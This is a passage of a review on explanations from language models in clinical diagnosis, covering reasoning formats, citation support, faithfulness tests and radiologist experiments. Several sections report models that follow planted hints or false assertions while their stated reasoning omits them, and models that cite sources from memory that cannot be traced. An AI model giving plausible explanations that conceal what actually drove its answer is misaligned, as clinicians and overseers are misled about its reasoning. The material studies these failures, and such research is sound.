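A clinician who learns that 75% of a model's samples agree still has to decide whether to follow the answer. An explanation gives reasons the clinician can check against the patient's record and their own knowledge. Clinicians who checked such explanations found faulty reasons in those for most wrong answers, but also in those for some right answers (more than a third in one study).

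### Four forms of explanation

*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) uses this case in its prompts. A 55-year-old man has a fever, a dry cough and severe chest pain that began that morning. He had a heart attack two months ago. His doctor hears a scratching sound over the heart, and his ECG shows the same abnormality almost everywhere instead of in one area. His troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, is normal. He has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can follow a heart attack.

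| Form | What the prompt asks for | What the model writes about this man | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning, then a diagnosis | Recent heart attack, scratching sound and widespread ECG changes, therefore Dressler syndrome | Whether the findings match the record and the conclusion follows |
| Reason written after the answer | A diagnosis, then a defence of it | "Dressler syndrome", then a paragraph of reasons | The same points |
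| Ranked differential diagnosis | Possible diagnoses in order, with evidence for and against each | Dressler syndrome, new heart attack, clot in the lung, aortic dissection | Also whether a dangerous alternative is missing or rejected without a reason |
| Answer with cited sources | A source for every medical claim | Dressler syndrome, with links to guidelines or quotations from them | Also whether each source exists and supports the claim |

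A reason written after the answer cannot have influenced it. (Whether a chain of thought did is the subject of the next section.)

Omissions are harder to check than statements. Savage and colleagues' prompts include sample explanations of this case for GPT-4 to imitate. None of them mentions the man's normal troponin, which is good evidence against a new heart attack. The sample differential lists a clot in the lung and aortic dissection but gives no reason for rejecting either. Another sample raises the probability of Dressler syndrome to 10% and then gives 55% for a heart attack, yet its final diagnosis is Dressler syndrome. This looks like a writing mistake, but a hurried reader could easily miss it.

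Asking the model for a differential diagnosis mainly helps the reader, since it did little to improve accuracy. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 76% of 498 exam cases with an ordinary chain of thought and 78% with a differential, a difference that could be due to chance. The older GPT-3.5 did worse with a differential, falling from 46% to 38%.

Users cannot always read a model's chain of thought. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. Seventeen returned their full reasoning, six returned a summary and nine returned none.

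### Choosing an explanation after a vote

Because self-consistency ignores the reasoning, the software needs another way to produce an explanation. Suppose ten chains of thought for the man with chest pain give six votes for Dressler syndrome, three for a new heart attack and one for a clot in the lung. Four of the six winning chains use the normal troponin as evidence against a heart attack. The other two misread it as raised and attribute this to the inflammation. All six reach the right answer, but the two groups give conflicting reasons.

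The simplest way to explain the answer is to show one of the chains that reached it. If that chain is picked at random, there is a one in three chance that it contains the misread troponin. Even if it doesn't, the clinician sees only one of the five votes and can't tell whether the vote was unanimous.

Software could instead ask a model to pick the best chain. *ReasonMed* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to keep the two soundest chains and give a one-sentence reason for rejecting each of the others. But that prompt was designed for building training data and includes the correct answer. A model may judge badly without expert guidance. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that experts and an AI judge gave to the same explanations. The correlation was between 0.01 and 0.27, depending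 on which model wrote the explanations. When the judge also had a list of the reasoning steps that experts considered necessary, the correlation rose to between 0.68 and 0.87.

A summary of several chains can report the split vote and the conflict over troponin if the prompt asks for both. Otherwise, it may include only what the majority chains share, such as the scratching sound, and leave out the troponin. The clinician would then not know that the chains disagreed or see the evidence that could settle the disagreement.

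The third option is to have the model write a new explanation for the winning answer. As with ensemble refinement, the new text may correct the misreading or add another mistake. This explanation is written after the answer is chosen, and can be tidier than any of the chains that produced the votes. Showing the vote count and one chain for each answer would hide less from the clinician but give them more to read.

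Liévin and colleagues used three prompts to ask InstructGPT which factor most strongly indicated a poor prognosis for a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia. Two chains ended with his age, and one ended with his chromosomal abnormality, which is correct. A vote among the three would return the wrong answer and discard the only chain with the right one. But that chain was hardly convincing either. It began with the claim that children do better than adults, later listed every factor as a sign of a poor prognosis, and ended with the chromosomal abnormality without comparing it with the others.

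### How often the reasons are correct

Wrong reasons can help a careful reader catch a wrong answer, but they can also cause problems when the answer is right. If the model diagnoses the man with chest pain correctly but its explanation includes a raised troponin that he doesn't have, his doctor may look for heart damage that isn't there, or notice the mistake and reject the diagnosis.

Three studies counted faults in explanations from older models. In Liévin and colleagues' study, a medical expert who was also a co-author annotated 50 of InstructGPT's chains of thought. Savage and colleagues examined 100 explanations from GPT-4. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had nine physicians check the explanations for 207 answers to picture-based questions from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

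| Model | Fault | Right answers with this fault | Wrong answers with this fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Incorrect reasoning step | 2 of 16 | 29 of 34 |
| InstructGPT | Wrong or insufficient knowledge | 4 of 16 | 25 of 34 |
| InstructGPT | Misreading of the question | 1 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| GPT-4 | False logic | 18% | 65% |
| GPT-4V | Any flaw in reading the image, recalling knowledge or reasoning | 35.5% | Not reported |

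Faults were much more common in explanations for wrong answers, so finding one is useful evidence that the answer is wrong. If GPT-4 is right 78% of the time, as it was for differential diagnosis, the rates in the table imply that an answer with sound logic is right 89% of the time and one with false logic 50% of the time. A clinician who rejected every answer with false logic would reject about as many right answers as wrong ones. This calculation assumes that the clinician notices every fault.

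Spot checks are less informative because a wrong chain of reasoning can be partly correct. Of InstructGPT's 34 wrong chains, 20 contained at least one correct reasoning step and 22 correctly recalled some relevant knowledge. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a related difficulty in medical reasoning, where one step leads towards the wrong diagnosis but each later step can look plausible by itself.

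When GPT-4V answered correctly, the most common flaw in its explanations was a faulty description of the image (27.2% of correct answers), followed by faulty reasoning (12.4%) and faulty medical knowledge (8.9%). In one case it correctly diagnosed a rare form of syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause. Multiple-choice questions probably make such cases more common, because a model can make a mistake and still choose the right option, as *ReasoningFlow* (2026) suggests for science questions.

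The physicians who checked GPT-4V had the official answers and explanations, which a clinician with a real patient would not have. Jin and colleagues also found that physicians tended to find more hidden flaws in specialties where the reviewing physician had answered more of the questions correctly (a rank correlation of 0.92 across nine specialties). If this holds in practice, the clinicians who most need advice will have the most trouble spotting a bad explanation.

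Explanations are rated more favourably when people judge them as a whole than when they check each part. In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, health professionals compared GPT-4V's explanations with experts' explanations. When GPT-4V answered correctly, they preferred the expert's explanation in 19 of 95 comparisons and GPT-4V's in 15, and the other 61 were ties. When it answered incorrectly, they preferred the expert's in 47 of 55 comparisons and never preferred GPT-4V's.

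### Ratings of models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still leave out much of what experts look for. Zhou and colleagues had ten medical experts examine explanations from 12 models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, for 500 difficult questions. The experts decided which reasoning steps each question required and counted how many appeared. The average share of required steps included ranged from 45.3% for Med42-70B to 75.9% for MedGemma-27B.

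MedGemma-27B's explanations scored highest, but it chose the right answer only 38.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for o3. This is partly because the scoring gives points for required steps and subtracts nothing for false statements. A thorough explanation can therefore score well even if it ends in the wrong answer.

The AI judge gave much higher scores than the experts did. Without the experts' list of steps, it scored the same 12 models between 82% and 91%. This is a reason to be cautious about the results of Braitsch and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 1,008 explanations from 17 models. It gave 91.1% of them at least six out of ten, the usual threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, and two of the three highest-rated models were also Claude models. The researchers checked only 50 of the ratings.

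The 32 models in that study averaged 56.3% accuracy. Each model had to request test results before it diagnosed a patient with blood cancer, and in the final stage the models obtained only 26% of the available information. An explanation can follow soundly from the results a model has seen and still be wrong because the model never requested the decisive one. For example, a model that did not request the troponin result could produce a reasonable argument that the man with chest pain is having another heart attack.

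The most recent large study in which physicians compared answers measured their preferences, so it gives no error rate. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five criteria. They chose its answer more often than the other one by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 points on source quality.

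The source-quality result is hard to interpret because the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. Physicians who rated the same pair also agreed little more than chance on which answer was easier to verify (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenEvidence sent the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it, although its lead also held among those without accounts.

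### How a model gets its sources

A model that writes references from memory may cite articles that don't exist. Retrieval is meant to prevent this. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up. Software splits guidelines, papers and textbooks into passages and turns each passage into an embedding. It then turns the question into an embedding, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites these passages.

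The model can add citations as it writes, attach them to a finished answer, or write its answer from passages selected beforehand. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* includes prompts for all three. Attaching citations afterwards is risky because the model has to find support for claims it has already made.

A passage whose embedding is similar to the question's may not help to answer it. For example, a search about chest pain after a heart attack could return mostly passages about second heart attacks. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check 16 retrieved passages for each of 200 questions. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages among the 16.

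The models then chose poorly among these passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. It also supplied about 10% of its references from memory, and the researchers could not trace 13% of those. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, supplied 38% from memory, and the researchers could not trace 77% of those.

Experts judged 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements correct when it cited an irrelevant passage and 97.1% when it cited a relevant one. An irrelevant citation was therefore only a weak sign that a statement was false, but clinicians could not use it to confirm the statement.

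### Why a real source may not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the patient and the decision. Web search has largely solved the problem of nonexistent sources. Models without web access gave working links only 40–70% of the time, according to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024).

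Checking whether a source supports a claim means comparing the two. Wu, Wu and colleagues automated this with SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and has a language model check each one against the cited source. Its verdicts agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. In the later version of their study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), they report that between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

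Exact quotations make checking faster, because the clinician doesn't have to search a long document. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions based on four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the wording, and a language model judged whether the quotations supported the whole claim. These are the results for four of the models, as percentages of all their claims:

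| Model | Exact quotation attached | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after a further search of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the shortfall came from details that went beyond the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised that a pregnant woman take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug and the dose but did not mention the twelfth week. The missing evidence was usually in the text that the larger models had read, as the last column shows. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences are harder to support in full, but it did worse even on sentences of similar length. A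 prompt that required quotations to cover every point of a claim improved most models but did not eliminate the shortfall.

The test was favourable because the guidelines contained the answer to every question. It also measured only whether the quotations supported the claims, not whether the claims were correct. A quotation from an out-of-date guideline can support a wrong claim, and a claim can be correct even though its quotation is too short to prove it.

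The third question depends on the patient. Suppose a model recommends ibuprofen for the man with Dressler syndrome and quotes a guideline that recommends it for inflammation of the sac around the heart. The source exists and supports the claim, but doctors usually avoid ibuprofen soon after a heart attack and use aspirin instead.

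## Whether an explanation shows how the answer was reached

A model's explanation can be medically correct, with sources that support every claim, and still not show why the model gave its answer. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

Suppose a triage nurse wrote "probably Dressler syndrome" in the notes of the man with chest pain. The model diagnoses Dressler syndrome and cites his recent heart attack, the scratching sound and the widespread ECG changes, all of which are in his record. But if the nurse had written "probably a clot in the lung", the model would have diagnosed that instead and cited his cough, fever and sudden pain. The note determined the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it, so the man's doctor would think the model had independently confirmed the nurse's suspicion.

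Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require a faithful explanation to identify all the factors that affected the answer and to describe correctly how they led to it. It does not have to describe every calculation inside the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) expresses this requirement as a path along which information passes from the question to the chain of thought and then to the answer. The nurse's note influenced the answer without passing through the chain of thought.

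Expert ratings of accuracy cannot detect such a shortcut. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be correct and complete even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the prompt, damage the chain of thought, or edit the facts of the case, and observe what happens.

### Planting a cue

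Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

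Models that reason at length before answering mention cues more often than ordinary models, but not reliably. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a test in which a black square marked the right answer in every worked example and then a possibly wrong option in the real question. Three reasoning models mentioned the square 17–35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model. Barez and colleagues describe another test from 2025, in which the prompt contained an explicit answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

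Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. The researchers also repeated Turpin's fixed-letter test, which had almost no effect on these models, so newer models may no longer have that weakness.

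A clinical prompt can include an earlier doctor's mistake from the patient's record, but it is unlikely to contain the words "the correct answer is". In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 questions to compare sentences that gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option with sentences that simply asserted the option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's visible response mentioned the misleading sentence.

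| Model | Chose the false option: made-up evidence | Chose the false option: bare assertion | Mentioned the evidence | Mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

A response that ignores a false cue has no need to mention it. Among GPT-5.4's responses that did not mention the cue, only 2% had adopted the false option when the cue was made-up evidence, but 61% had when it was a bare assertion. About half of all its responses to bare assertions therefore adopted the false option without mentioning the assertion. The assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the false option by 71 percentage points when the prompt attributed it to an authority, and by 4 when the prompt attributed it to the patient.

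The chain of thought is more informative than the response that users see. The two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in 81–98% of their chains. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap for 12 open reasoning models, which acknowledged a hint in about 87.5% of their chains and 28.6% of their final answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a smaller model look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 78% of them when reading gpt-oss-120b's chains, but at most 32% when reading any model's responses. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the smaller model's instructions after studying the same data. Leading models often do not return their full chains, so clinicians usually have only the response.

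Some researchers argue that tests of this kind overstate unfaithfulness, because a chain that omits a hint may still contain the reasoning that produced the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers took chains in which the model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and attached the beginnings of these chains to the same questions without the hint. The model still moved towards the hinted answer, more strongly when the beginning was longer. The paper calls this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same gradual drift in 40 medical chains from their smallest model. A doctor could therefore find each step of such a chain sound and miss the bias, which lies in the selection of steps.

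### Damaging the chain of thought

If the chain of thought determines the answer, damaging the chain should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. They cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In a second test, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option.

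The chain's effect on the answer varied by task. On algebra problems, the full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their chains, perhaps because they could answer more questions without them.

If the answer stays the same after the chain is damaged, that suggests the model had settled on it before writing the chain. A changed answer shows that the chain affects the answer, but the chain may still leave out something important, as it does when the model is nudged toward an answer. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness.

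A chain of reasoning that would fit either answer is another warning sign. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Chains that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as chains that led to the same answer, although a similarity score can easily miss one decisive word. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

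### Removing the evidence that an explanation cites

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing the case instead of the reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 MedQA questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o-mini correctly linked a newborn's small jaw, cleft palate and heart defect to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the jaw and palate findings did not change its answer, so the researchers counted them as reasons the model had cited but not used.

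That inference is premature. Exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who relied on all of them might also keep the diagnosis if one were removed. The same problem affects two other findings of the study. Removing a clue changed right answers less often than wrong ones (21.2% compared with 39.8%), and it changed fewer answers when a model's answers were more consistent across repeated runs (a correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that consistent answers may rest on shortcuts. But an answer that hardly varies between runs is also likely to stay the same when one clue is removed, whether or not the explanation is faithful. The method is also unclear in places. The researchers report that removing "DiGeorge syndrome" changed the newborn's diagnosis, but the printed case never names the syndrome.

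### An audit of 14 models

The largest medical study of this issue is *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* by Xu, Gao and colleagues (August 2026). They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, a general set of exam questions. They made 17 kinds of edit to the chain of reasoning and 13 to the question, and collected about 364,000 outputs.

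One MedMCQA question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease that affects people who live at high altitude for years. The model's new chain of thought still described acute mountain sickness, and its answer was still acetazolamide.

Xu and colleagues made 10,615 edits of this kind in total across 11 open models. The edits changed the patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition, or negated a finding (for example, "reports fever" became "does not report fever"). Software checked whether the new chain mentioned the change and whether the answer was different.

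| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The researchers focus on the 72.9%, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. It ranged from 25.6% to 95.9% across models. A chain might use an edit without repeating the new word, so they also had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the edit. This gave almost the same rate, 74.3%.

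In a further test, cutting chains of thought short, deleting or reordering steps, changing numbers and inserting irrelevant sentences had little effect on accuracy. The median change was close to zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points. In another test, nine of the open models did about as well without a chain of thought as with one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning is largely "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the final answer.

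The 72.9% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it combines misreadings with harmless omissions. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible, or at least not clearly wrong, in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually not a mistake, and failing to mention the edit may not have been one either. If the man in the potassium question becomes a woman, the answer is still spironolactone, and a good explanation could leave out the patient's sex. Edits to age or sex were possible in 87% of the MedQA questions. The mountain sickness chain is a clearer failure, because it describes a condition that is no longer in the question.

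It is harder to excuse the 16.6% of cases in which the edit changed the answer and the chain did not mention it. The clinicians also judged 75 answers that had changed after an edit, and they agreed that ten of the changes were harmful. In one, editing the patient's age or sex changed the answer from urgent to non-urgent in a case that resembled sepsis.

The tests on damaged chains are also inconclusive. Some of the damage was slight, such as swapping two neighbouring steps, and the model still had the original question, so it could have repaired the chain and kept its accuracy. Accuracy would also stay the same if as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In addition, writing out their reasoning did not make these models more accurate on the questions tested. Chains may matter more in tasks where they do raise accuracy, such as deciding how urgently a patient needs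 care.

The 11 open models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the other three, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers had saved only the answers to the edited questions, not the chains, so the 72.9% does not cover them. It also does not cover the stronger models of late 2026. The audit establishes that small models often write reasoning for exam questions that has little effect on their answers.

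### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Models working together on a case, called agents, can agree on an answer for conflicting reasons, just as samples from one model can. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) gives the example of two agents that both diagnose pneumonia, one because the left lung is white on the scan and the other because the right lung is. At least one agent has misread the scan, but a system that compares only the diagnoses would report a consensus.

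*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains correctly that atropine blocks the signals that slow the heart. Another claims that it stimulates the heart as adrenaline does. The third claims that it prevents the breakdown of acetylcholine, which would slow the heart further. A doctor who believed the third explanation might substitute neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

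Agents that discuss a case do not necessarily reason more alike afterwards. Wang and Yang had three agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-72B, answer 499 difficult medical questions, read each other's responses and answer again. Among agents that agreed on the answer, contradictions fell from 14.4% to 5.4% of the reasoning steps compared, but the similarity of their reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. Accuracy did not change. The fall in contradictions may not be real, because the comparison left out the 14.2% of questions that had no majority answer after the debate.

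Outright conflict also seems to have been uncommon. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct MedQA answers for which the agents' reasoning was least similar after a debate. In 23 of them the agents gave different but compatible reasons, which can strengthen a conclusion, and in two they cited conflicting facts. Wang and Yang then required each agent to state a claim, name the medical fact behind it, and agree or disagree with a specific claim by another agent. The agents' reasoning became much more similar, but the number of conflicts among the 50 least similar cases rose from two to 12, probably because explicit claims make conflicts easier to detect. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower, which could be due to chance.

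Bolla and colleagues report that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. However, two runs of the same model shared only 3–14% of concepts, so much of the difference between models may come from wording. Comparing reasons requires comparing their meaning, as in ProbeGuard's rationale check, which is used to determine whether to withhold an answer.

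### When an unfaithful explanation is still useful

A doctor can check a claim without knowing whether it influenced the model's answer. The doctor can look for the scratching sound in the man's record and confirm in a textbook that it fits Dressler syndrome. Evidence that supports the diagnosis still does so if the model wrote the explanation after reaching its answer. Xu and colleagues accept this point, and say that a decorative chain can still help a reader check an answer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and propose that experts verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of trying to explain its internal workings.

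Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. They argue that developers and users should stop asking models to give reasons for their answers, because text that resembles human reasoning encourages people to defer to the model instead of checking. They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they concede that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether clinicians check, which experiments can measure.

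An explanation written to support a fixed answer tends to leave out evidence against it, and even a careful reader may not notice. An explanation that may be unfaithful also cannot show that the model weighed the evidence cited, that the patient's age or sex had no influence, or that the model would reason the same way about the next patient. Yet researchers often treat explanations as if they could show this. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the chain as an account of how the model works.

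In the chest pain case, the explanation can help the doctor decide whether Dressler syndrome fits the findings, but it cannot show whether the model relied on the nurse's note to reach that diagnosis. To find out, the doctor would have to remove the note from the prompt and ask again.

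## Experiments on explanation formats and clinicians' accuracy

Even an unfaithful explanation might help clinicians decide when to follow a model. To test this, researchers have to compare advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. If they only compare explained advice to no AI, any improvement could come entirely from the model's diagnosis rather than its explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that separates the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and heat map. The heat map added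 only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Without the prediction-only condition, the study would have shown only the six-point gain from the prediction and heat map together.

Trials that give doctors access to a chatbot do not measure what its explanations contribute. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two such trials that compared GPT-4 with conventional resources. In one, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the other, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

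A fair test of explanations also needs to include some wrong advice. In the experiment in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment with both correct and wrong advice, in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

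If a share q of the advice is right, an explanation that adds g points to accuracy on right advice and costs l points on wrong advice changes average accuracy by

q × g − (1 − q) × l

Based on Khanna and colleagues' figures, explanations would raise average accuracy by 2.5 points if the AI were right 80% of the time and by 3.9 points if it were right 95% of the time. They would lower it if the AI were right less than 52% of the time. A higher average therefore doesn't by itself show that explanations help people judge advice.

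### Three formats in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on the format of model-written explanations. 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic quizzes. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The original quiz is multiple-choice, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis.

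The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4.

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's output | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | One diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
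| Differential diagnosis | 30 | Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points |

The chain-of-thought group also scored 7.2 points higher than the bare-diagnosis group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), or about one and a half more cases out of 20, and 9.7 points higher than the differential group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors.

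### Better explanations or better advice

The format changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4 got one more right with a chain of thought than with a bare diagnosis, and three more than with the first diagnosis of its differential. Radiologists who copied GPT-4's first answer would therefore have scored 5 and 15 percentage points higher, respectively, with a chain of thought. A large part of the advantage could have arisen even if nobody had read the reasoning.

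The researchers checked this using only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with only a diagnosis, 94.0% with a chain of thought and 95.8% with a differential. The chain of thought no longer had a significant advantage, and the differential group, which had gained least in the main analysis, had the highest accuracy.

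Spitzer and colleagues reply that this check leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The check is also small, as the percentages suggest that only eight of the 20 cases qualified. Scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was right on all of them. If so, the check cannot show whether a chain of thought helps when the advice is wrong.

They also reply with a regression on all the cases that controls for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with a chain of thought as with a bare diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with a differential. This supports the view that format itself affects accuracy. But GPT-4 was not right on all the same cases in each format, and some cases were harder than others, so part of the remaining difference may be due to case difficulty.

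Further adjustments gave mixed results:

- After controlling for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the chain-of-thought group was 15.1 points ahead of the group without AI, but its leads over the other two formats were no longer significant.
- After controlling for decision time and for the length of GPT-4's output and the radiologists' answers, its lead was 4.6 points over no AI and 2.5 points over a bare diagnosis.

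The second adjustment may remove part of a real effect, because an explanation can help by making people read more and think longer. Even so, the evidence that a chain of thought is better than a bare diagnosis is weaker than it appears from the headline figure of 12.2 points.

### How often radiologists followed wrong advice

If step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, those who saw it should have rejected more of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses than those who saw only a diagnosis. The table shows how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, counting only its first diagnosis when it gave a differential.

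| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | Differential | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

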